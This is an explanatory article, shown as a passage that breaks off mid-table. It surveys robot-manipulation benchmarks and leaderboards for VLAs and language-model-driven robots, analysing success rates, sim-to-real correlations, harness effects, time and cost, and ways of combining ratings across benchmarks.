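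Small programs called predicates detect success by checking the simulated state, for instance whether every bottle is inside the bin. Policies also get partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object and holding it over its destination. As with BEHAVIOR's gift baskets, a policy can pass in a way nobody wanted. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that put all the plastic bottles in the bin, as instructed, but also put in an orange. The trial counted as a success because the bottles met the condition. RoboLab therefore also logs wrong objects, drops and collisions.

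### From 28% to over 80% in seven months

The developers first tested five policies, with ten trials per task, or 1,200 trials each:

| Policy | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% | 43 |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% | 27 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0% | 17 |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0% | 12 |
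| PG-Bin | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0% | 10 |

π0.5 did about as well on moderate tasks as on simple ones, so the difficulty formula is only a rough guide. Its failed trials on complex tasks still earned 35 points of partial credit on average, which means that it often completed some of the steps.

The results for individual skills are harder to interpret. π0.5 succeeded in 66% of trials on the seven tasks that involve counting, but in 10% on the twelve that require working out how to use or handle an object. The higher score on the counting tasks may be due to objects that are easy to pick up rather than skill at counting, since PG-Bin also did far better on those tasks (23%) than overall.

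Scores have since risen quickly. By mid-October 2026, the world action model FLUX 3 Action had reached 42.9% on the official leaderboard, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 57.1% for the language model GPT-6 Astra. In November, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reported 82.8% for AMP1, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, and attributed most of the remaining failures to faults in the benchmark. RoboLab-120 may therefore soon be too easy to separate the best systems, although NVIDIA designed RoboLab so that users can add tasks quickly.

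Scores on a few selected tasks can differ greatly from scores on the full set. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) ran five trials on each of ten RoboLab tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of the 50 trials, compared with 57.1% on all 120 tasks. The choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different software to connect the model to the robot. But π0.5 also scored higher on the ten tasks (36%) than on the full set.

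### Cameras, lighting, objects and wording

To measure the effect of outside factors, the developers used two simple tasks: putting a banana in a bowl, and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. They changed the conditions and recorded the success rates of three policies:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Strong shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
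| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Very bright light | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Objects placed within 10 cm of the usual spot | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Within 20 cm | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Camera beside the robot moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

The table has no row for the unchanged scenes, so readers can only compare the changes with one another. Moving the wrist camera hurt all three policies more than moving the outside camera did. It was the most damaging change for π0.5, whose success rate was 25 points lower than when the outside camera moved. Widening the range of object positions from 20 to 30 centimeters lowered π0.5's success rate by 32.5 points, perhaps because some objects were then hard to reach.

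*RoboLab* concludes that the models were robust to lighting. That fits the results for π0.5, but π0 failed every trial with strong shadows or very bright light. The paper also concludes that new backgrounds and table textures reduced success by less than 5%. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials with new backgrounds, so this can only be right for π0.5 if its normal success rate was below about 90%. Its results with changed lighting suggest that the normal rate was higher.

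The wording of instructions had a large effect across the whole benchmark. Each task has a vague, a default and a specific instruction. π0.5's success rate was 28.0% with the default wording and 15.3% with the vague one. NVIDIA says too much detail can also lower performance.

Most policies also did worse with more objects on the table and on tasks with more steps. The figures for longer tasks are less reliable because they compare different tasks. π0.5 failed all tasks with six or eight subtasks but succeeded in about 20% of trials with seven. Most of those trials came from one task, dropping cubes and blocks into a bin, which repeats the same easy movement.

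### Why researchers don't do this on real robots

Testing the 11 changes in the table on a real robot would take 77 hours for one policy, at 70 trials per change and six minutes per trial. NVIDIA calculates that a policy with a 90% success rate in 70 trials could have a true rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing that range to 88.0% to 91.8% would take 1,030 trials per change, or more than 1,100 hours in total.

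Testing factors separately also misses combinations. A policy might cope with dim light or a moved camera, but not with both. Five factors with four settings each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each once on a real robot would take over 100 hours. Motors would warm up and daylight would change during that time, so the factors being studied would no longer be the only ones changing. *RoboLab* reports that the simulator needs about 30 hours on one graphics card for 100 tasks. The simulator can also restore all conditions not being studied exactly.

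Even in a simulator, the number of separate tests soon becomes impractical. RoboLab's developers therefore also vary conditions at random and use statistics to find which ones go with success. If θ stands for the conditions in a trial, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) × p(θ)

The left side describes how common each condition is among the successful trials. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials with the wrist camera almost in place, 100 with it moved slightly and 100 with it moved a lot, and the robot succeeds 80, 50 and 20 times. The three groups then account for 53%, 33% and 13% of the 150 successes. If the camera position made no difference, each would account for about a third.

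A neural network estimates this distribution without sorting the trials into groups, and can handle several factors at once. Successes were concentrated in trials where the wrist camera was close to its normal position, but were more spread out across positions of the outside camera. Success was most common when objects were about half a meter from the robot, probably because it could reach them easily there.

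These experiments answer NVIDIA's second question only for simulated robots. The developers didn't repeat the changes on real robots, where a policy could be more sensitive to lighting, for example, than the table shows.

### NVIDIA as organizer and entrant

NVIDIA runs the RoboLab leaderboard and enters its own models, including GR00T N1.6 and the Cosmos3 policies. Its model developers could learn about the tasks before other entrants, or use RoboLab scores to choose between versions of a model.

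The results don't show obvious favoritism. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 did poorly in the first test and later placed 19th in a breakdown by skill on the company's leaderboard. But another NVIDIA model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, had the highest success rate on complex tasks (25.3%) among the policies compared in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). The tasks and code are public, so outsiders can rerun any model whose developers have released it, though they can't check how many versions a company tried before submitting one. NVIDIA is revising the submission process.

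### Do simulated rankings match real ones?

NVIDIA's evidence comes from comparing RoboLab with RoboArena. Four policies had results on both benchmarks, which ranked them in the same order: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PG-Bin. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would agree completely one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

The scores themselves agree less well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.68. RoboArena's evaluators found π0 much better than PG-Bin, but both nearly always failed on RoboLab. NVIDIA considers the order more important, because RoboArena's ratings aren't success rates. The comparison also includes only VLAs, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model that scores 80% in simulation would do as well on a real robot.

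Three other projects have made their own comparisons with real robots:

| Benchmark | Real test | Policies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | RoboArena's ratings | 4 | Same order, correlation 0.68 |
| PolaRiS | The same six scenes on real robots | 4 | Average correlation 0.9, lowest 0.81 |
| RobotArena ∞ | One task with a carrot | 3 | Same successes and failures |
| X2Real | Eight copied tasks | 1 | Correlation 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |

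RoboDojo tested more policies, ten, both in simulation and on real robots, but its real tasks weren't copies of the simulated ones.

### Rebuilding real scenes

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence in the table because it compares several policies in matching real and simulated scenes. It starts with a two-to-five-minute video of a real scene. A program uses Gaussian splatting to convert the video into thousands of small colored discs, which can show the scene realistically from any angle. The program also builds solid surfaces for the physics simulation, and another program makes 3D objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually under an hour overall.

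SimplerEnv pasted a photograph behind the simulated robot, which doesn't work for a camera that moves with the wrist. PolaRiS can produce wrist camera images because it rebuilds the scene in three dimensions.

PolaRiS tested each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in a simulated copy of that scene. The real and simulated results had an average correlation of 0.9. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's progress scores. LIBERO scores were much less useful, since nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% while their real performance varied widely. A simulator that generates video instead of calculating physics also ranked policies wrongly, because its videos often showed false outcomes when the robot touched an object.

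But PolaRiS has to change the policies slightly, because without this step the simulated scores weren't accurate enough to rank them. It trains each policy briefly on a mixture of 90% real recordings and 10% simulated ones. The simulated recordings, about 350 of them, come from other scenes and tasks, so they mainly help the policy adapt to simulated images. Too much of this training makes the simulated scores match real results less closely.

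Simulated images were the main problem for π0-FAST in an experiment that tested simulated images and simulated arm movements separately. The policy's performance didn't drop when it received real images and the arm's movements were simulated, but it fell by about 25% over three tasks when the policy received simulated images and the real arm moved. The tasks involved only rigid objects and little precise contact, so simulated physics could matter more in other tasks.

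*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the work by using software to turn videos from existing robot datasets into about 100 simulated scenes. Crowd workers then watch two policies attempt the same task and say which did better, without knowing which policy is which. More than 7,000 of these preferences were used to rank four VLAs with a Bradley-Terry model. Both this ranking and a vision-language model's scores of the videos placed RoboVLM and CogACT above Octo and SpatialVLA.

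That agreement is evidence that the automatic judge is reasonable, but both judges assessed simulated robots. The only comparison with a real robot used three of the policies and one task, putting a carrot on a plate. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and Octo failed in both. Guessing each policy's result by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight.

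RobotArena ∞ provides better evidence about how scene changes affect policies in simulation. All four policies did much worse when the researchers replaced the background, and they also did worse in scenes based on datasets that most of them hadn't trained on. SpatialVLA, which has extra components for representing space, handled swapped object positions better than the others did.

### One policy on eight tasks

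The Chinese company X Square Robot released X2Real in September 2026. It has 44 tasks and tests a broader range of skills than the other three, including memory, tool use and moving objects. It also covers robots with two arms or wheels. The company matched its simulated arms to the real ones to within millimeters.

*X2Real Technical Report* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results, but this measures something different from the correlation in PolaRiS. It is based on the results of a single policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on eight tasks. Tasks that were hard for this policy on a real robot also tended to be hard in simulation. The correlation doesn't show whether X2Real would rank two policies correctly.

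Simulated and real results also agreed much better on easy tasks. On the five that needed little precision, the correlation was 0.99 for progress and 0.96 for success. When the policy had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, it succeeded in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones, where a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy unable to continue. The policy can also behave differently in simulation when success rates are similar. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but in a typical simulated trial it needed about ten attempts to pick up the spoon.

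X Square Robot's main ranking uses policies that have trained on simulated recordings, whereas Wall-OSS-0.5 had trained only on real ones for the comparison above. The success rates are:

| Policy | Conditions similar to training | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| wall-oss-preview | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| π0.5 | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| DreamZero | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The company's own internal model ranked first, and the company also designed the test and trained the competing policies. The ranking also differs from some results on real robots. DreamZero led RoboArena but did far worse than π0.5 here. Wall-OSS-0.5 came last in this table, although the company had chosen it for the real comparison because of its top performance on ManipArena, the real-robot benchmark that supplied the eight tasks. The benchmarks use different tasks and training data, so these differences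 don't prove that the simulator is wrong. But nobody has yet shown that X2Real's ranking holds on real robots.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

Even a correlation close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a simulator identifies the best policy. Consider five invented policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 50% |
| B | 58% | 54% |
| C | 55% | 57% |
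| D | 20% | 18% |
| E | 5% | 6% |

The overall correlation is 0.98, but the simulator ranks the best three (A, B and C) in reverse order, and the correlation among them alone is −1. The large gap between these three and the other two produces nearly all of the overall correlation.

PolaRiS's high correlations may partly have the same cause, since one of its four policies was PG-Bin, which also had this effect on RoboArena's figures.

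The mistake matters little to a developer who wants to discard weak versions of a policy, since the simulator correctly puts D and E at the bottom. But a buyer who chose C instead of A would lose seven percentage points. To avoid this, the buyer could use the simulator to make a shortlist and then run enough real trials to compare the shortlisted policies.

### Contact, cloth and liquids

None of these comparisons covers the full range of household chores. RoboLab mainly uses rigid objects on a table and lists cloth, cables, bags and tasks that need precise force among its gaps. Jangir and colleagues give plugging in a charger as an example of contact that simulators still reproduce poorly. In Jain and colleagues' pan-cleaning task, the robot is told to scrub a frying pan but gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan, so the correlation for that scene doesn't show whether simulation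 predicts how well a robot scrubs.

X2Real's default simulation method also works only with rigid objects so far. The company hasn't tested it with cloth or with particles, which simulators often use to represent liquids. BEHAVIOR's simulator includes cloth and liquids, but there are no matching real trials to check its scores against. A policy's simulated score for folding laundry or pouring soup could be right, but there is much less evidence for it than for a score for putting a banana in a bowl.

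## AA-Robotics and Robocurve: ranking language models that control robots

General language models produced several of the best RoboLab scores in late 2026, and some organizations now run tests designed for such models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, had them control a real robot arm in October and a simulated humanoid in November. Robocurve tests them on real robots with tasks from RoboDojo. A language model can't move a motor by itself, so each entry in these rankings combines a model, a harness and a robot. Changing any of the three can change the ranking.

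### From a camera image to a movement

Earlier language models mostly gave robots high-level instructions, which other software turned into movements. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify the exact positions that the gripper should move to, as Williams explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). A typical trial runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, one or more camera images and the gripper's current position.
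2. The model chooses a movement. It may write a short program, call a ready-made tool or simply name a point in the image.
3. The harness converts this into joint angles, and the robot moves.
4. The harness sends back new images and the position that the gripper actually reached.
5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

The third step involves some geometry. Suppose the model marks a cup in the image. If the cup is u pixels from the left edge, the middle of the image is c pixels from it, the depth camera measures a depth of d, and the lens has a focal length of f pixels, the cup's distance to the right of the camera's center line is

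x = (u − c) × d ÷ f

With u = 440, c = 320, d = 0.5 meters and f = 600, the cup is 0.1 meters to the right. The same formula gives its height. The harness then converts the point from the camera's coordinates to the robot's, and uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint angles that would put the gripper there. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) lists both steps among the tools that a harness can provide to a language model.

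If the harness has the camera's direction wrong by one degree, the gripper will miss by about 9 millimeters at half a meter. A good model may detect the miss in the next image and correct it. But if the harness doesn't send another image until the arm has closed the gripper and lifted it, every model will fail in the same way.

Additional software can also make up for missing tools. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system that gives a language model only basic functions and uses a supervising agent to combine several candidate programs into one. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat programs written by people on four of seven tasks, so a better harness can improve results without any change to the model.

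### The same model with different controls

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of connecting GPT-6 Astra to a single two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick out a named object from three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Toropov used the same 20 scenes for each method.

Astra succeeded in 30% of trials when it wrote a complete program beforehand that found objects with an image-recognition model and planned the arm's path. It succeeded in 90% when it chose the movements itself during the trial, using the images. The 95% Wilson intervals are 15% to 52% and 70% to 97%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The program usually identified the right object but failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because Astra had to account for every case before the trial.

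In a third method, Astra chose from a fixed set of movements described in text. Astra succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test, which had one object and one container. A laboratory that tried only this method might conclude that Astra was bad at controlling robots.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem at Anthropic with older models and more kinds of robot. In one experiment, language models sent movement commands to a simulated arm doing kitchen tasks from LIBERO. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of them. The researchers then gave the models a cursor, a small red cross they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten selected tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and colored outlines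 of the objects made little difference, although they contain similar information.

The language models also supervised MolmoAct, a VLA. MolmoAct proposed each action, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model did much better than when it controlled the robot directly, but worse than MolmoAct alone. A program that accepted every proposal would therefore have beaten them all on these familiar tasks. The supervised ranking partly measured how often a model accepted MolmoAct's proposals unchanged.

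Mythos Preview led in direct control but fell behind Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as a supervisor, because it too often replaced actions that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do by itself, Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share. One of the Opus models would be a better supervisor for a reliable VLA, but Mythos Preview would be a better choice if the robot often faced unfamiliar tasks.

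Camera views and thinking time also affected some models more than others. In tests where the models steered a simulated four-legged robot, replacing the robot's forward view with one from behind and above lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale and raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7, which widened the gap between them by about 14 points. Mythos Preview's score ranged from 40.2 to 54.1 across different settings for thinking time, while Opus 4.6's ranged only from 37.8 to 40.4.

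For the tests that required balance, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model decided what to do. Balancing a legged robot in real time would need about 83 commands a second, but the models could send only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even with the pauses, none of them got the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. The simulation in the BEHAVIOR Challenge also waits for the policy, so neither set of results shows what would work in real time.

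### AA-Robotics: the tower that was finished too early

Artificial Analysis published the first version of AA-Robotics in October 2026. Language models controlled a physical arm in the company's laboratory and attempted eight tasks. In one trial, a model finished building a tower, kept adjusting it and failed.

A person usually stops a VLA's trial once the robot has succeeded. For example, a RoboChallenge trial ends when the drawer is open. A language model that controls a robot often has to determine when the task is done, so it can complete the task and still fail the trial if it doesn't detect that it has finished. The same movements would have counted as a success if the rules had scored the first moment when the tower was complete.

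Counting the first success measures whether the model can build the tower, which is useful to a researcher studying its control of the arm. Counting only the final state also measures whether the model stops once the tower is built. A person who leaves a robot to work alone needs it to do both, so the stricter rule is better for choosing a robot assistant.

### AA-Robotics-Sim: five practice episodes and ten scored ones

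The simulated test followed in November. It uses a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks vary widely:

- *Reasoning and careful movement:* play a given melody on a toy piano, make the chess move that gives checkmate, and add a number on an abacus.
- *Picking up and placing:* carry a box to a shelf, put a dish in the dishwasher, and put laundry in the washing machine.
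- *Assembly and tools:* fit a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, pour water through a coffee dripper, and water plants.
- *Walking:* reach a goal without moving a package.

Each task has measurable criteria for success. For the coffee dripper, at least 150 milliliters must go through and at most 5% may spill. For the chess puzzle, the board must show checkmate and the robot's hand must be open. A model can therefore fail the chess puzzle by choosing the wrong move or by dropping the piece.

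Before the scored episodes, the model practices each task five times in different scenes. It may save notes, code and instructions for itself. The harness keeps only these files and starts each of the ten scored episodes with a fresh copy of them. The room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody are different in every scored episode.

Full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer. The last column follows from the other figures, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals:

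| Model | Score | Successes in 100 episodes | Interval | Average score of unsuccessful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 51% to 70% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 34% to 53% | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 32% to 51% | 22 |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 got about as far as each other when they failed, so Astra's lead comes almost entirely from completing more episodes. The intervals for their success rates overlap slightly, but a direct comparison is more precise. The 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n episodes each is approximately

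p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

This gives a difference of 18 ± 14 percentage points between Astra and Fable 5.2, or roughly 4 to 32. There are therefore enough episodes to support Astra's lead, but not to pin down its size. The difference between Fable 5.2 and Sol is 2 ± 14 points, so either could be better. Distinguishing true success rates of 43% and 41% would take about 9,500 episodes for each model.

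The formula understates the uncertainty in these comparisons because all ten scored episodes of a task start from the same practice notes. If a model learns something wrong during practice, it may repeat the mistake in all ten. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of 18 successes is less than two tasks' worth of episodes, so unusually good notes on one or two tasks could account for much of it. Repeating the whole process, including the practice, would show how much the scores vary.

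Some tasks also do little to separate the models. All nine models reached the walking goal in every episode. They put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. Those three and the walking task account for 40 of its 61 successes. For someone who wants a robot to do household chores, the dishes and laundry results matter more than the overall score of 71.

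### Robocurve and RoboDojo-RC

Robocurve is a two-founder company that wants to independently test robots on real jobs. According to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, its free software, Inspect Robots, can run both VLAs and language models and records what happened in each trial. In an early test, Claude Fable 5 controlled a pair of YAM arms and sometimes did better than the VLA MolmoAct2. Both models used the same arms, but the language model needed a harness that the VLA didn't.

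RoboDojo-RC, Robocurve's real-robot test, groups tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark into tiers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, scored 97% on the six tasks in the first tier but 60% on putting the cap on a pen.

If six tasks count equally and average 97%, none can score below 82%, because the other five can contribute at most 500 of the 582 points needed. The pen result therefore can't be one of the six scores behind that average, and must come from a different set of trials or use a different measure. Astra can be almost perfect on a group of easier tasks and still fail often at one that requires precise alignment, so the average is a poor guide to how it would handle a pen.

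Language models do much worse on the hardest tasks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which also combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, reports that the best model fully completed one in ten of these tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in tokens, the small pieces of text and image data that a language model processes.

These are totals per success, so they include the failed attempts. At a success rate of one in ten, that works out to about 3 minutes and $11.50 per attempt. Each attempt is fairly quick, but most fail, so someone who needed the task done would wait half an hour on average, not counting the resets.

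### RoboColiseum: the same harness for every model

RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with 78 tasks, connects all its language models to one harness, Agent2Act. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) dates the benchmark's first results, for four language models, to October 20. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra second with 75.99%, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

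A lead of 0.29 points is negligible. If the scores were simple success rates, confirming a difference that small would take about 340,000 trials of each model. The results for separate abilities are more useful. Among the four language models, Opus 5.5 led on spatial understanding and general manipulation, and Astra led on following instructions and coping with changes to the scene. All four scored below a specialized robot policy called Paimon on general manipulation, which includes opening doors and pouring. The language models did better than the specialized policies on following instructions and spatial understanding.

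The shared harness makes this a fairer comparison of models than one in which each developer supplies its own. It doesn't make the comparison independent of the harness, because Agent2Act may suit one model better than another. The organizers also tested how much individual parts of the harness contribute by removing them one at a time:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Feedback on how far a movement missed its target | Success on instruction tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes |
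| Depth information | Success fell to 80%, but the average time became shorter |
| Record of earlier actions | Successes at putting a block in a box fell from four of four layouts to two of four |

The drops in success rate could be partly due to chance, since falling from 90% to 80% in a ten-trial test means one more failure. Feedback had a clearer effect on the model's behavior. Without it, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, which suggests that the model spent much of its time recovering from movements it hadn't been told were inaccurate. In the two trials that failed when Astra had no record of earlier actions, it picked up the block but then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

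A single sentence in the prompt can also affect the result. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both arms. If one team includes such hints in its harness and another doesn't, the first team's model will appear better at handling pots.

Such hints didn't solve the problems with fine movements. Astra picked up a phone and a network cable but couldn't line up the connectors. With a many-fingered hand, it failed to pick up a bowl even after the researchers described the shape of the fingers and palm.

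### Robots' Last Exam: whole jobs, with and without a body

Robots' Last Exam tests complete jobs, such as making a latte or scanning a customer's shopping. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes the exam's first round, in which nine models attempted 16 simulated jobs. Each model receives the order but no list of steps. In the latte task, poorly packed coffee affects how the drink brews.

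The organizers ran every job in two ways. In one version, the model controlled two grippers that floated freely in the air, along with a movable camera. In the other, it had to do the same job with the Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms whose joints limit where the grippers can go. The table shows the number of jobs completed:

| Model | Floating grippers | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
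| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The other six models also completed no jobs with the robot body. The three models in the table finished eight jobs with floating grippers and none with the Astribot, which is good evidence that the body made the work harder. These results don't show whether the main obstacle was reaching the objects, planning around the joints or seeing past the robot's own arms.

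Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra reverses their order on AA-Robotics-Sim, but it is weak evidence. Each model attempted each job only once. Even if Fable 5.2 also completed the one job that Astra did, their results differ on only four jobs. If two equally good models differed on four jobs, one of them would complete all four and the other none one time in eight.

Fable 5.2 used 38% of its tool requests for programming and handling files, including processing images to see them more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra used none for this and more than 80% for movements. Programming may have helped Fable 5.2 with the long jobs, but the organizers would have to retest it without programming tools to find out.

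Success on single steps didn't carry over to whole jobs. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of 80 separate steps, each started from a correctly prepared scene. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete a five-step job 2.8% of the time. Opus 5.5 completed two jobs, more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because some jobs had several easy steps.

Before including a job, the organizers had a reference agent complete it with access to the simulator's internal data. This rules out impossible jobs, but it doesn't prove that the cameras show enough to do the remaining ones. The organizers also compared the simulator with a real two-armed robot on pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a garbage bag. Control programs that GPT-6 Astra had written and debugged in simulation succeeded in 85.6% of all trials on the real robot, and the success rate for each task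 was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. This is evidence that the simulator's physics is accurate for short actions, but small errors could still add up over a whole job.

### Time limits and cost

Fable 5.2's runs in Robots' Last Exam took about five hours each on average and used about 54 million input tokens. If failed runs took as long as successful ones, it needed 16 hours for every job it completed. With a one-hour limit, it would probably have completed far fewer jobs, and its lead might have disappeared. In RoboColiseum's experiment, a 45-minute limit would allow enough time for an average trial with movement feedback but would cut off an average trial without it.

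The following invented models show how the choice of limit and measure can reverse a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes within 5 minutes | 50% | 20% |
| Successes within 30 minutes | 55% | 80% |
| Average cost per 30-minute attempt | $3 | $12 |
| Cost per completed task | $5.45 | $15 |

The last row shows the cost per completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Model A ranks higher with a five-minute limit and Model B ranks higher with a thirty-minute limit, but Model A is still cheaper per completed task. A factory that can let the robot try again might choose A. Someone who asks a robot to carry a full glass would care more about B's higher success rate, because a failed attempt costs more than the tokens.

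Cost per completed task is also very uncertain when success is rare. Suppose a 10% success rate on RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks came from 2 successes in 20 trials. The Wilson interval for the true rate would run from 3% to 30%. At $11.50 an attempt, the expected cost of a completed task could then range from about $38 to more than $400.

A harness can reduce both time and cost by leaving less of the work to the language model. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system for tasks that require memory, in which GPT-6 Astra chooses each step, π0.5 carries it out and a small model checks whether it is finished. The system succeeded in 79% of episodes, called Astra fewer than four times per episode and took 81 seconds on average. Three models contributed to that score, so it can't be compared directly with the score of a language model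 that chose every movement itself.

Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements, which is fine for building a tower of blocks but too slow to catch a slipping glass. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes to take over robotics completely. Astra is also too large to run on the robot, so a robot that depends on it needs a smaller model as a backup in case the internet connection fails.

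## The Robot Intelligence Index, PhAIL and Epoch AI's report: three ways to sum up scattered results

Each robot benchmark covers its own set of tasks and policies, so none shows how the whole field is doing. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton points out that there are many benchmarks but few leaderboards that organizers keep up to date. PolaRiS, for example, includes only the policies its developers chose when they wrote their paper.

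Three projects from 2026 try to sum up what robots can do, each for a different purpose. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines results from many benchmarks to show which policy leads. PhAIL measures how much work a robot gets through in one warehouse job, which helps a company judge whether the robot would pay for itself. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks to establish what robots can do at all.

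### One rating from many benchmarks

Averaging each policy's scores wouldn't produce a fair ranking, because a policy that had entered only easy benchmarks would come out ahead. Playground instead rates policies by how likely they are to outscore one another on the same benchmark. Two policies that have never taken the same test can still be compared through rivals that both have faced. The scale works like that of the Bradley-Terry model, which RoboArena uses for its evaluators' preferences:

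odds that A outscores B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)

| Rating gap | Odds | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 801 | 101 to 1 | 99% |

The last row is the gap between π0, rated about 1,250, and GPT-6.2 Astra, rated 2,051. Playground puts Astra's odds of outscoring π0 at 104 to 1, which fits the gap, allowing for the rounding of π0's rating. Claude Fable 5.2's odds against π0 are about 50 to 1, so Astra should outscore Fable on roughly two benchmarks in three.

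The number 400 has no special meaning. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls a similar conversion of its language model ratings "purely cosmetic", because it doesn't change any predictions. On Playground's scale, DreamZero's lead over π0.5 on RoboArena would be about 100 points.

Odds of 100 to 1 for GPT-6.2 Astra over π0 describe how often Astra gets the higher score, however small the margin, not how much more capable it is. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Astra scored 79 on the company's physical robot arm and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 78. On the simulated humanoid, Astra led by more than 17 points. Both count as wins for Astra. A policy that scored one point higher than its rival on every benchmark would have enormous odds of outscoring it, but a user might never notice the difference.

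The odds of 100 to 1 also depend on a chain of comparisons with policies rated between the two, so an error anywhere in the chain affects the estimate. Nobody has observed those odds directly. That would take well over a hundred benchmarks, and Astra had been out for only six days when Playground published its figures.

### When one shared entrant decides the order

Suppose that an index compares policies task by task. Policies A and B take one benchmark with 20 tasks, and B and C take another. A and C never meet, so B provides the only link between them. The last column shows what happens if C's benchmark had tested B with a badly placed camera and the organizers then repeat the test properly:

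| | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Second benchmark, B retested |
|---|---|---|---|
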